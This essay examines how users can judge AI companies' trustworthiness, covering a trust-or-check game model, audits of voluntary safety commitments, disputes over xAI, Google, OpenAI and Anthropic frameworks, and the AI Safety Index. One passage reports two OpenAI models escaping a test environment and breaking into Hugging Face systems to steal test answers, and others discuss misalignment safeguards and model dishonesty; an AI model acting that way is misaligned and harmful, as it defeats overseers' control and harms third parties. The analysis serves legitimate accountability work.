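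Part of a developer's record goes out of date when it releases a new model, because the old model's error rate is evidence only about the old model. The developer's habits, such as whether it delayed earlier releases when tests went badly, are better evidence about what comes next. Even good habits may not be enough if the new product does something the developer has never tried.

New owners or managers can change how a company behaves while keeping its name. Patell and Guest call this "type shift" when it happens in states, and they point out that the same people's aims can change too. Suppose a user is 80% confident in a company's present managers but thinks there is an even chance that a takeover will replace them. She knows nothing about the people who would take over, so she would be 50% confident in them. Her confidence in the company's future conduct should then be 65%, halfway between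 the two, even though the old managers did nothing wrong.

Higher stakes weaken the inference in a different way. A company that turned down a £1 million commission from a hotel chain has not shown that it would turn down a much larger one. Patell and Guest use "power shift" for a change so large that present behaviour and penalties are a poor guide to what follows. They have in mind a state with a decisive military advantage, but a milder version could affect an AI company that becomes indispensable to its customers, or one that is about to run out of money.

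Repeated evidence from one source can look stronger than it is. Suppose a trustworthy company would issue a favourable safety report with probability 0.8 and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.4. Each report doubles the odds that the company is trustworthy, so five would raise a user's confidence from 50% to 97%. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, likelihood ratios multiply this way only if the results are independent, meaning that for a given kind of company, one report's result doesn't help predict the next. If the same team wrote all five reports using the same method, any bias in the first probably affects the others. In the extreme case, the last four add nothing, and the user's confidence should stay at 67%. One report by someone with a different method and employer could be stronger evidence than those four combined.

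### A game of trusting and checking

Besides weighing evidence that others supply, a user can look for her own. But checking takes time and money, and developers may behave differently if they know that nobody checks. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this with evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own.

The players are users and developers, who meet in pairs for a series of rounds. Developers make either safe or unsafe AI. Safe AI costs more to make, and unsafe AI brings a penalty, such as a fine, when a user adopts it. Users choose among five strategies. One group always adopts the product without checking, and another never adopts it. A third adopts it at first, checks every round, and stops using it if it was unsafe in the previous round. A fourth begins the same way but checks only occasionally after seeing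 several safe rounds in a row. The fifth instead checks only occasionally after several unsafe rounds.

In the main numerical example, a pair meets for ten rounds. A safe product is worth 4 to the user in each round and an unsafe one does her harm worth 0.8. The developer earns 4 when a user adopts, pays 0.5 for safety, and pays a penalty of only 0.1 for unsafe AI. The developer's average earnings per round are then:

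| Type of user | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopts, never checks | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Adopts and checks | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Never adopts | −0.5 | 0 |

An unsafe developer earns more than a safe one from users who never check, but far less from users who do, because those users leave after one round. If every user adopts at first, these figures imply that unsafe development becomes more profitable once about 89% of users have stopped checking. The remaining 11% or so protect everyone else, but they alone bear the burden of checking. This makes the arrangement weak, because a user who faces only safe developers always does slightly better if she stops checking.

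The outcome then depends on the cost of a check. In one simulation with this weak penalty, developers quickly became safe when checking cost little. When a check cost 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles as users checked less, developers exploited them, and users went back to checking. When it cost 1, a quarter of what a safe product was worth, most users stopped checking, developers became unsafe, and users then abandoned the technology. In another simulation, where players learned by trial and error, safe development survived higher costs because some users kept checking.

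Bashir and colleagues identify three simple outcomes that can be stable. Safe AI with wide adoption is stable if the penalty is greater than the extra cost of safety. Unsafe AI with wide adoption is stable if the penalty is smaller than that cost and the product still benefits users. Unsafe AI that nobody adopts is stable whenever the product would harm users, however large the penalty, because a developer with no customers has no reason to pay for safety and no user gains by being the first to try the product.

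They conclude that cheap checking and strong penalties are both necessary, which is a little too simple. Cheap checks kept developers safe in the simulation even though the penalty was only a fifth of the cost of safety. But according to their own analysis, a state in which every developer is safe can't be stable with a penalty that weak, so cheap checks may only have delayed the decline. Even with a strong penalty, users' strategies influence whether the population reaches safe adoption or gets stuck with no adoption. The penalty is also an average over all breaches, caught or not, so if regulators catch one in ten, the fine must be more than ten times what the company saved.

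The model contains no data about real users or companies. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that it also simplifies by assuming that all users face the same costs, that players meet at random, and that regulators appear only as a penalty. It has no deployer between the developer and the user. In the model, trust means checking less often, so a user who has given up checking because it costs too much counts as trusting.

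Two further assumptions make checking look more powerful than it is. The first is that checks always give the right answer, whereas real tests can be fooled, as Volkswagen was still doing with diesel emissions tests in 2014. The second is that each developer is either safe or unsafe for the whole series of rounds, so a user who relaxes after three safe rounds never faces an unsafe fourth. The model therefore leaves out the company that behaves well until its users depend on it.

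Another assumption, that each user does her own checking and keeps what she learns to herself, has the opposite effect. Real users can read the same newspaper or audit, so one competent investigation can inform millions of people who would never have checked anything themselves.

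## Have AI companies kept their promises?

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing their models for dangerous abilities, guarding them against theft, rewarding outsiders who find flaws and reporting publicly on what the models can do. The White House created no system for checking whether the companies kept these promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive check.

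### Eight promises and thirty questions

The commitments were too vague to score directly, so Wang and colleagues split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using words from the commitments. The seventh commitment, on risks to society, became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, takes steps to advance privacy, and takes steps to protect children. Scoring 16 companies required 480 answers. The researchers used only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, excluding leaks, journalism and outside analysis. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 75.6% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

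OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%, or four. The average was 54% according to the conference paper's abstract, 53% according to Wang and colleagues' preprint, and 52.5% when calculated from the scores listed for individual companies. Companies did worst at showing that they protect their model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They averaged 17% on this, and eleven scored zero.

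A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. As they stress, it does not prove that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could have kept the other seven without saying so. It may also have had good reason to say little about how it protects its model weights, since a full description would help a thief. Some signatories hardly develop models and had little to protect. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed something.

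A point can also mislead. The average score for watermarking, which means marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them, was 92%, partly because companies that generate neither passed automatically. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child exploitation there. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but by the standard of the previous section this is almost worthless as evidence, because any company selling a product would do the same.

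The scores are therefore a better measure of how far companies let outsiders check them than of how well they behaved. They also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did, since a company may already have been doing what it promised.

Vague wording makes a promise easy to keep. In July 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman's view that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. The companies had promised to reward people who report flaws in their systems. Google, Microsoft and Meta all had reward schemes, but excluded "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The schemes arguably still complied, because the promise did not specify which flaws had to count.

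Some companies also judged their own compliance generously. Meta claimed to have met the commitment to share information with governments and other companies by publishing material about its models that anyone could read. Salesforce cited a reward scheme without stating that it covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues recommend promises that are precise, suited to what each company does, and open to public checking, for example through a report six months later on what the company did about each one. They praise Anthropic for a web page that matches its commitments to its actions, but note that such a page doesn't show that the actions were sufficient.

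### The Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made a promise that is easier to check. They agreed that by the next summit, in France in February 2025, they would each publish a safety framework, meaning their rules for testing models and for what they will do when models become dangerous. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records the agreement and the signatories that joined later.

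METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated that December, counted 20 signatories and 12 published frameworks, ten of them from the original 16 companies. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows the same 12 and names six signatories that have published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The 12 exclude IBM, which has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

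This is better evidence than the White House scores, because the companies promised to publish a framework, and any company without a public one has broken that promise. But the promise was fairly easy to keep, and the frameworks vary in content. Only eight of the 12 set out conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. The Seoul text also allows companies to change their approach as long as they explain the change publicly, so a company could weaken its framework every year without breaking the commitments.

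### What can become of a promise

Once a company has published rules, the harder question is whether it follows them when a new model is ready to sell. There are five broad possibilities, and some reflect worse on the company than others.

| Outcome | What the company did | What users can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | What its words required | Little if that was easy, more if it was costly |
| Broken | Something its words ruled out, while they were still in force | Its other promises deserve less belief |
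| Reinterpreted | Something its words seemed to rule out, relying on its own reading of them | Less harm to its credibility if it published that reading before it mattered |
| Rewritten | Changed the words, then followed the new ones | It may be honest about its rules, but its current rules are a poor guide to its future ones |
| Impossible to check | Something that outsiders cannot see | Almost nothing about its conduct, but something about its willingness to face checks |

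The Midas Project, a campaign group, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the group, describes four disputes from 2025 and 2026. Midas wants stricter rules for these companies, so its reading of their promises needs as much scrutiny as the companies' own.

### xAI's honesty threshold

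xAI, the developer of the Grok models, was late with its Seoul framework. It published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version six months after the deadline. The new version had an unusually clear rule. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, the honesty benchmark described earlier.

Gallagher reports that one week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a system that carries out tasks than in one that only talks.

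If the rule had no exception for coding models, xAI broke it. xAI could have written such an exception a week earlier if it had wanted one. It might have a better defence in the framework's introduction, which METR quotes and which refers to thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". A company can't easily break a rule that it only said it might use, but this defence would also mean that xAI had promised very little.

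Outsiders could see the problem only because xAI had set a numerical limit on a public benchmark. A rival with a vaguer rule could have released the same model without any visible breach, which makes it awkward to judge companies by their broken promises. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just within the limit, but complying with a rule that lets a model lie in almost half of these tests does little to justify trust.

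### Google's updated Deep Think

On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult reasoning. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google's framework commits the company to new safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

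Midas asked whether Google had published any evaluations of Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When Midas asked again, Google said that it had also run further evaluations and that they showed the launch was safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later, with separate safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start, and that for seven days the public used a model whose evaluations it could not see.

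The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. The jump in the score doesn't prove it either, since part of the jump may come from comparing a special reasoning mode with the ordinary model. But an increase that large looks material whatever caused it, so Google's first answer, that the old evaluations were enough, seems inconsistent with its own rule.

Google's second answer may well be true. The rule Gallagher quotes requires Google to run evaluations, but she quotes no deadline for publishing the results. If Google ran the tests before the launch, it kept its promise, but this is impossible to check. The case therefore gives users only a slight reason to change their view of Google's safety testing. Google's change of answer is more concerning, because it suggests that the company was less than forthcoming when asked.

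### OpenAI's missing condition

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. When a model reaches High in cybersecurity, the requirements include safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are meant to contain a model that works against OpenAI while the company's own staff are using it.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. In the accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring of internal use did not work in real time and would not be adequate for a formal report on such safeguards. OpenAI also wrote that it had "recently realized" that its framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High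 cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text, though the critics' reading is better. The framework mentions long-range autonomy in the column that describes the risk from such models, and a separate table links autonomy to a report on misalignment safeguards. But the column listing what OpenAI must do, where a reader would look for such a condition, doesn't contain one. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, who read the documents and found no ambiguity.

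Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, it was less cautious about long-range autonomy than about cybersecurity. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability. But it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it had seen no evidence of autonomy, while admitting that it had no robust test for it. The system card reports that US government testers saw the model making progress on difficult cyber tasks after "tens of hours" of work. This is a reason to be as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, though it does not establish autonomy in the framework's sense.

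The timing also counts against OpenAI. It announced the narrower reading in the document that introduced the first model the broader reading would have covered. Few people would have objected if it had clarified the rule months earlier. A company might do this because it had drafted its rules carelessly or because it wanted to avoid following them. OpenAI deserves some credit for pointing out the problem in its own report. The Midas Project alleged that the release also broke a California law, which OpenAI denies.

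### A partial pause

The dispute resumed in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...* (2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days, so OpenAI could hardly cite a lack of autonomy again.

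Critics also cited a more demanding promise, that if a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Johnston read the framework as plainly placing the models at that level, but conceded that there was room for argument. One of the two definitions of Critical requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack qualified. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it considered the models Critical, but promised a technical report after its review.

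The same rule soon applied to another model, Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. The company paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and reported that after the Hugging Face incident the company had paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It had then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted a large training run on 28 August. The company now judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release.

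OpenAI gave up training time and delayed a product, which a company that ignored its framework would not have done. But the framework requires it to "halt" development, and some development continued. OpenAI could reply that this requirement ends once it has specified adequate safeguards, and that it specified them before it gave Astra the rating. Outsiders can't check this because they don't know when Astra first had the relevant abilities or when OpenAI settled on the standard. On the public evidence, OpenAI partly kept this promise. Even partial compliance is better evidence in its favour than its first place in the White House study, which it could earn largely by publishing documents.

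### Anthropic's pause commitment

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to putting specified safeguards in place if a model reached a specified level of dangerous ability, and to pausing development if it couldn't meet those requirements. In February 2026, the company released version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the core commitment to pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defended the change. Gallagher reports that he argued the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors kept building. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, put more weight on competition, and told TIME that the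 company couldn't make unilateral commitments while its rivals were "blazing ahead".

These are different arguments. Karnofsky's is about honesty. If a rule requires a very expensive pause when a model crosses a threshold, the company has a motive to misjudge whether the model has crossed it. He is right, and his argument also gives users a reason to doubt any company's finding that its own model falls just short of a threshold. But it supports having someone outside the company make the judgement at least as well as it supports dropping the pause. If no result can force the company to stop, its staff can test more candidly, but their findings also have less effect.

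An outside judge would not address Kaplan's argument that if one careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, the world may be no safer and the careful developer loses its influence. The weakness of this defence is that Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise. A commitment to pause was always going to be hardest to keep when a rival was close behind, which is also when users most needed to know what Anthropic would do.

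Gallagher cites two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for enormous training runs won't accept commitments that reduce their returns. She partly agrees with Anthropic about the cause, since she thinks the policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. But she proposes a different remedy. She wants independent bodies to write the standards and check compliance, with the same rules for everyone.

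Other companies besides Anthropic have weakened promises of this kind. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic AI risks, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", though they gave Anthropic the highest grade of any company.

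In February 2025, OpenAI promised in an update on its voluntary commitments that the next version of its safety framework would ensure "the highest standards of safety and responsibility" (OpenAI, 2025). When that version appeared in April, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, would now consider releasing models it judged to be high-risk if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. It would even consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework again.

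### Breaking a promise and rewriting it

Breaking a promise, by acting against its terms while they are in force, is different from rewriting it and then following the new terms. On the public evidence, Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment but did not break it. Nobody in these disputes has shown that it continued work the old version required it to stop.

Whether a company broke a promise or openly rewrote it matters for judging its integrity. Breaking a promise leaves users with a false belief about what the company is doing now, whereas openly rewriting it lets them know that their old belief is out of date, so they can object or take their business elsewhere. Companies can also have good reasons to rewrite safety rules. Researchers learn more about the dangers, and a rule written for an older model may require a useless test, so users would have reason to worry about a company that never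 revised its framework.

However, a rewritten promise may be no better than a broken one as a guide to what a company will do in a year's time. Suppose, for illustration, that a user is 90% confident that a company will follow whatever rules are in force, but thinks a particular rule has only a 50% chance of surviving until it is needed. If the company would not take the precaution it requires without the rule, she should be 45% confident that the company will take it. A company can therefore be scrupulous about its current rules and still give users little assurance about the future.

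The direction and timing of a change help show whether a company is correcting its rules or escaping them. We would expect a company that is learning to tighten some rules and loosen others, well before any model is affected. If a company instead removes its most demanding rule as its models approach the threshold, it may never have intended to follow that rule, or it may have intended to and then found it too demanding. Users can't easily tell which is true, but they may not need to know in order to predict whether the company will keep its next demanding promise.

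Companies could make it less convenient to rewrite their rules. A developer could promise, for instance, not to weaken any rule for a model already in training, and to publish every proposed change 90 days before it takes effect. It could still correct bad rules, but it would visibly break its promise if it declared a rule ambiguous or too burdensome and changed it the week a model was ready for release.

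## Can ratings of AI companies be believed?

Few users have time to compare successive versions of a safety framework. Several organisations do this kind of reading for them and condense it into a grade or score. One of the broadest ratings is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. It rates nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who find flaws in its models and how it responds to serious incidents.

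The indicators fall into six domains. The Institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave the companies a letter grade in each domain they reviewed. Indicators within a domain had no fixed weights, so each expert decided which mattered most. The Institute averaged the experts' grades into a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores into an overall score. It used the American scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, and a plus or minus changes the value by about 0.3.

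| Company | Overall grade | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The companies scored lowest in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The Index's summary lists the best grade there as a C-, but the highest grade in its table is a D+, which Anthropic and OpenAI received. Six of the nine companies got an F.

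### How much depends on the weights

Readers can roughly check Anthropic's overall score by converting its six letter grades to numbers and averaging them. The last column shows what the average would be without that row's domain.

| Domain | Anthropic's grade | Points | Average without this domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | 2.3 | 2.60 |
| Current harms | B- | 2.7 | 2.52 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | 2.7 | 2.52 |
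| Existential safety | D+ | 1.3 | 2.80 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 3.0 | 2.46 |
| Information sharing | B+ | 3.3 | 2.40 |

Anthropic's six domain grades add up to 15.3 points, an average of 2.55, but its published score is 2.66. The gap is probably due to rounding. The Institute works from the experts' average in each domain, not from the letter, and it appears to round letters down. For example, the table gives Anthropic a C+ overall, although 2.66 is much closer to a B-. If the domain letters are also rounded down, an average calculated from them will be too low, as it is for all nine companies.

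The overall grade depends partly on the Institute's decision to count all six domains equally. Leaving out existential safety would raise Anthropic's score to 2.80, a B-, while leaving out information sharing would lower it to 2.40. Either choice could be defended, because someone who wants to know whether a chatbot will keep her medical questions private may have no interest in the company's plans for superhuman AI, while those plans may be nearly all that matters to someone who fears human extinction. Equal weighting also means that each of the four governance indicators counts, on average, two and a half times as much as each of the ten on information sharing.

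The order of the top three companies is much less sensitive to the weights. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's. Reweighting the domains could hardly reverse that order unless almost all the weight went to risk assessment, where Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+ but OpenAI was slightly ahead. The order lower down depends more on the weights. xAI received an F for current harms, partly because of reports that people had used its Grok models to produce sexual images of children. Without that domain, xAI's letter grades would put it fifth instead of seventh, though the gaps are small enough that the fractional scores behind the letters could reverse this.

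An average also lets a company make up for a weakness in one area with a strength in another, but trust doesn't usually work that way. A user who learns that a company sells her data won't feel better because it publishes excellent safety reports. The same problem arises within the Current harms domain, whose nine indicators include benchmark scores, watermarking, privacy and military work. Reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children, yet Anthropic got the domain's highest grade. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike (Krishan, 2026)* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the company's system. People could reasonably disagree about how to weigh such military work against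 a good benchmark score, and a letter grade doesn't show how the reviewers did it.

### What the reviewers could not check

The experts worked mostly from public information. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". It also has difficulty distinguishing a company with poor safety practices from one that has good practices but says little about them. In response, it says it chose indicators on which the public evidence reveals meaningful differences between companies. For example, it does not grade how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. That is sensible, but a company could still earn a good grade while leaving its models easy to steal.

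The survey was meant to fill some of these gaps, and the five companies that answered it are the five with the highest scores. Responsible companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps a company's grade, because it is one of the 37 indicators and gives reviewers more evidence to credit. xAI answered the previous survey but not this one, and fell from fourth place to seventh. We can't tell how much the missing response contributed, since the reviewers had plenty of other criticisms.

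Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement, an open letter from October 2025. The letter calls for a ban on developing AI far beyond human ability until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Institute argues that signing publicly commits a company to restraint, but the indicator mainly measures agreement with a policy. A careful company could think the ban unworkable, and a careless one could sign because it has no prospect of building superintelligence soon. Of the nine chief executives, only Peng Zhang of Z.ai signed, and the reviewers still gave Z.ai an F for existential safety.

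These two indicators probably had little effect on the overall results. If the reviewers gave equal weight to the ten indicators in information sharing, the survey and the Statement together made up a thirtieth of the overall score and could change it by about 0.14 points at most. That is too little to affect the top four places, but it could have decided fifth place, where Z.ai, which did both, finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did neither.

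A more serious problem is that the Institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so nobody outside it can tell how far they agreed. A C could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that some gave an A and others an F. The written comments show at least one disagreement, over governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted in the companies' favour that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

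The Institute chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but several have strong public views on AI policy. Sneha Revanur, for instance, leads the advocacy group Encode, whose Nathan Calvin disputed OpenAI's reading of its own safety framework. Such views don't make a grade wrong, and people who know a field well usually have opinions about it. The Institute accepts that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements. Publishing the spread of grades, even without names, would let readers see how much the result depends on who was on the panel.

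### Three other ratings

Other organisations avoid some of these problems by asking narrower questions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored what companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, rates companies' published safety frameworks. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) looks at what companies reveal about their models' effects after release.

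| Rating | What it counts | Who scores | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency Index (Wan and colleagues) | 100 yes-or-no questions about disclosure, at 13 companies | Two researchers for each answer | Average of 41 out of 100; IBM first with 95, xAI and Midjourney last with 14 |
| SaferAI's ratings (2025) | How well safety frameworks identify, analyse, treat and govern risks | SaferAI | Nobody rated above "weak"; Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20%, xAI 18% |
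| Partnership on AI | Four practices for sharing information about a model's effects, at 13 companies | Two authors, from more than 150 sources | Leaders made significant progress on sharing usage data, and moderate progress on the other three practices |

The Transparency Index is the easiest of these to check. Its two scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 answers before discussing the rest. Scorers choosing at random, at the same overall rate, would have agreed more than half the time, so the figure is less impressive than it looks, but it is still good. The questions are factual, such as whether a company discloses the energy it used to train a model, and the scores don't measure whether the answer is a good one. A company can even earn a point by explaining that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it.

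Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's score also depends considerably on how much effort it puts into the assessment. They sent each company its provisional results, and the replies raised scores by an average of 9.7 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19. Some of this was real progress, because companies disclosed more, but some of it came from companies pointing out information the researchers had missed. One company declined to take part because its team was too busy to write a report.

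Companies that refuse to submit reports may also not be scored. The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports. They scored six others because of their importance, but left out the remaining ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, the share of companies agreeing to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

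The average score fell too, from 58 to 41, which the researchers describe as a deterioration in transparency. This is hard to establish from the averages, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. The 2025 average also included four companies scored for the first time, which averaged 21.5. Without them, it would have been about 49. Individual cases are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

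Partnership on AI compares the leaders on each practice with the rest of the field, so its published summary doesn't help a user choose between two companies. The summary also rates the rest of the field's progress on usage data inconsistently, as limited in one table and moderate in another. AIhub credits *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) to Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya.

All four ratings are about developers, so the travel agency's customer would learn nothing about the agency from them. None of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index covers whether a company takes money to recommend one hotel over another.

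### Do the ratings agree?

The AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index both cover eight of the same companies and rank them in a broadly similar order. The rank correlation is about 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. Anthropic ranks first of the eight in both. SaferAI's 2025 ranking of five companies matches the order in the AI Safety Index, except that it places Meta ahead of Google DeepMind.

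The ratings draw on much of the same evidence, so one false safety report could mislead several raters at once. Agreement between them is therefore less reassuring than it would be if they were independent. The AI Safety Index also takes its safety-framework indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI, though its own reviewers do the grading.

The disagreements between ratings are easier to learn from. DeepSeek comes fourth of the eight in the Transparency Index but seventh in the AI Safety Index. It releases its model weights, which counts towards transparency, but has published no safety framework. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, explained that Google scored low despite some good safety research because its policies contained few solid commitments. The AI Safety Index gives credit for research, which may be why Google does better there. Which rating to use therefore depends on what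 the user wants to know. IBM's 95 for transparency, for example, doesn't measure its safety, and the AI Safety Index doesn't cover IBM.

Even where the ratings agree, they may be measuring something other than responsibility. The three leading companies in the AI Safety Index are large and American, and can afford staff to write reports and answer surveys. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Krishan it was "a very interesting question" whether these companies do well because they are American or because they are the richest and have been doing this the longest, but he declined to speculate. Money can't be the whole explanation, since Meta got a D+ and Google scored far below the much smaller AI21 Labs on transparency.

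Chinese companies raise a similar difficulty. They publish fewer voluntary commitments, but the Future of Life Institute notes that this may be partly because they respond to regulations and official standards instead. The Institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese rules to make the comparison fairer, but it still attributes the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely to China's regulatory environment and not to the companies' own leadership on safety.

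### Does a good rating predict good conduct?

Misconduct can lead a company to disclose more, so disclosure is not always a sign of good conduct. xAI is one of only two companies in the AI Safety Index that publish system prompts, the standing instructions that guide a model's behaviour. It began doing so after two unauthorised changes to Grok's prompt in 2025, one of which led Grok to make racially charged statements. Publishing the prompts was a useful remedy, and it lets outsiders look for further changes, but it would be wrong to take it as a sign that xAI was unusually careful.

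The Future of Life Institute similarly found that public statements by leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from what their companies did, which made stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Its reviewers also marked companies down for weakening their commitments to pause, and found whistleblowing records that did not match written policies. The Index does therefore, to some extent, check what companies say against what they do, but reviewers can do this only where the companies' actions have become public.

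OpenAI provides a small test of whether the grades predict later problems. The reviewers ranked it first for risk assessment on evidence that ended on 3 June, and in July it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Nothing in the grade pointed to such an incident, but the written comments included a relevant weakness: outside testing had finished only after a period of broad use inside OpenAI. The Institute also recommended assessing the risks of internal use before it began. One incident can't show that the grade was wrong, because a company that tests its models hard may have more accidents in testing, and a more secretive company might not have disclosed the break-in.

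None of the four ratings comes with a test of whether high-scoring companies go on to cause less harm, and nobody else appears to have run one. Such a test would be difficult. Researchers would have to count only harms that occurred after the rating, because the AI Safety Index already includes past incidents in its grades, and adjust for how many people use each company's products and how readily it admits mistakes. With only nine companies, a rank correlation between ratings and harm would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Most of the necessary data are also missing. Partnership on AI found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are.

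Until someone runs such a test, a very low grade is probably better evidence than a fairly high one. A company can earn much of a good grade by writing things down. As with published principles, this is easy enough that failing to do it is more informative than doing it. A low grade is weaker evidence against a small company, or one whose government expects reports in private.

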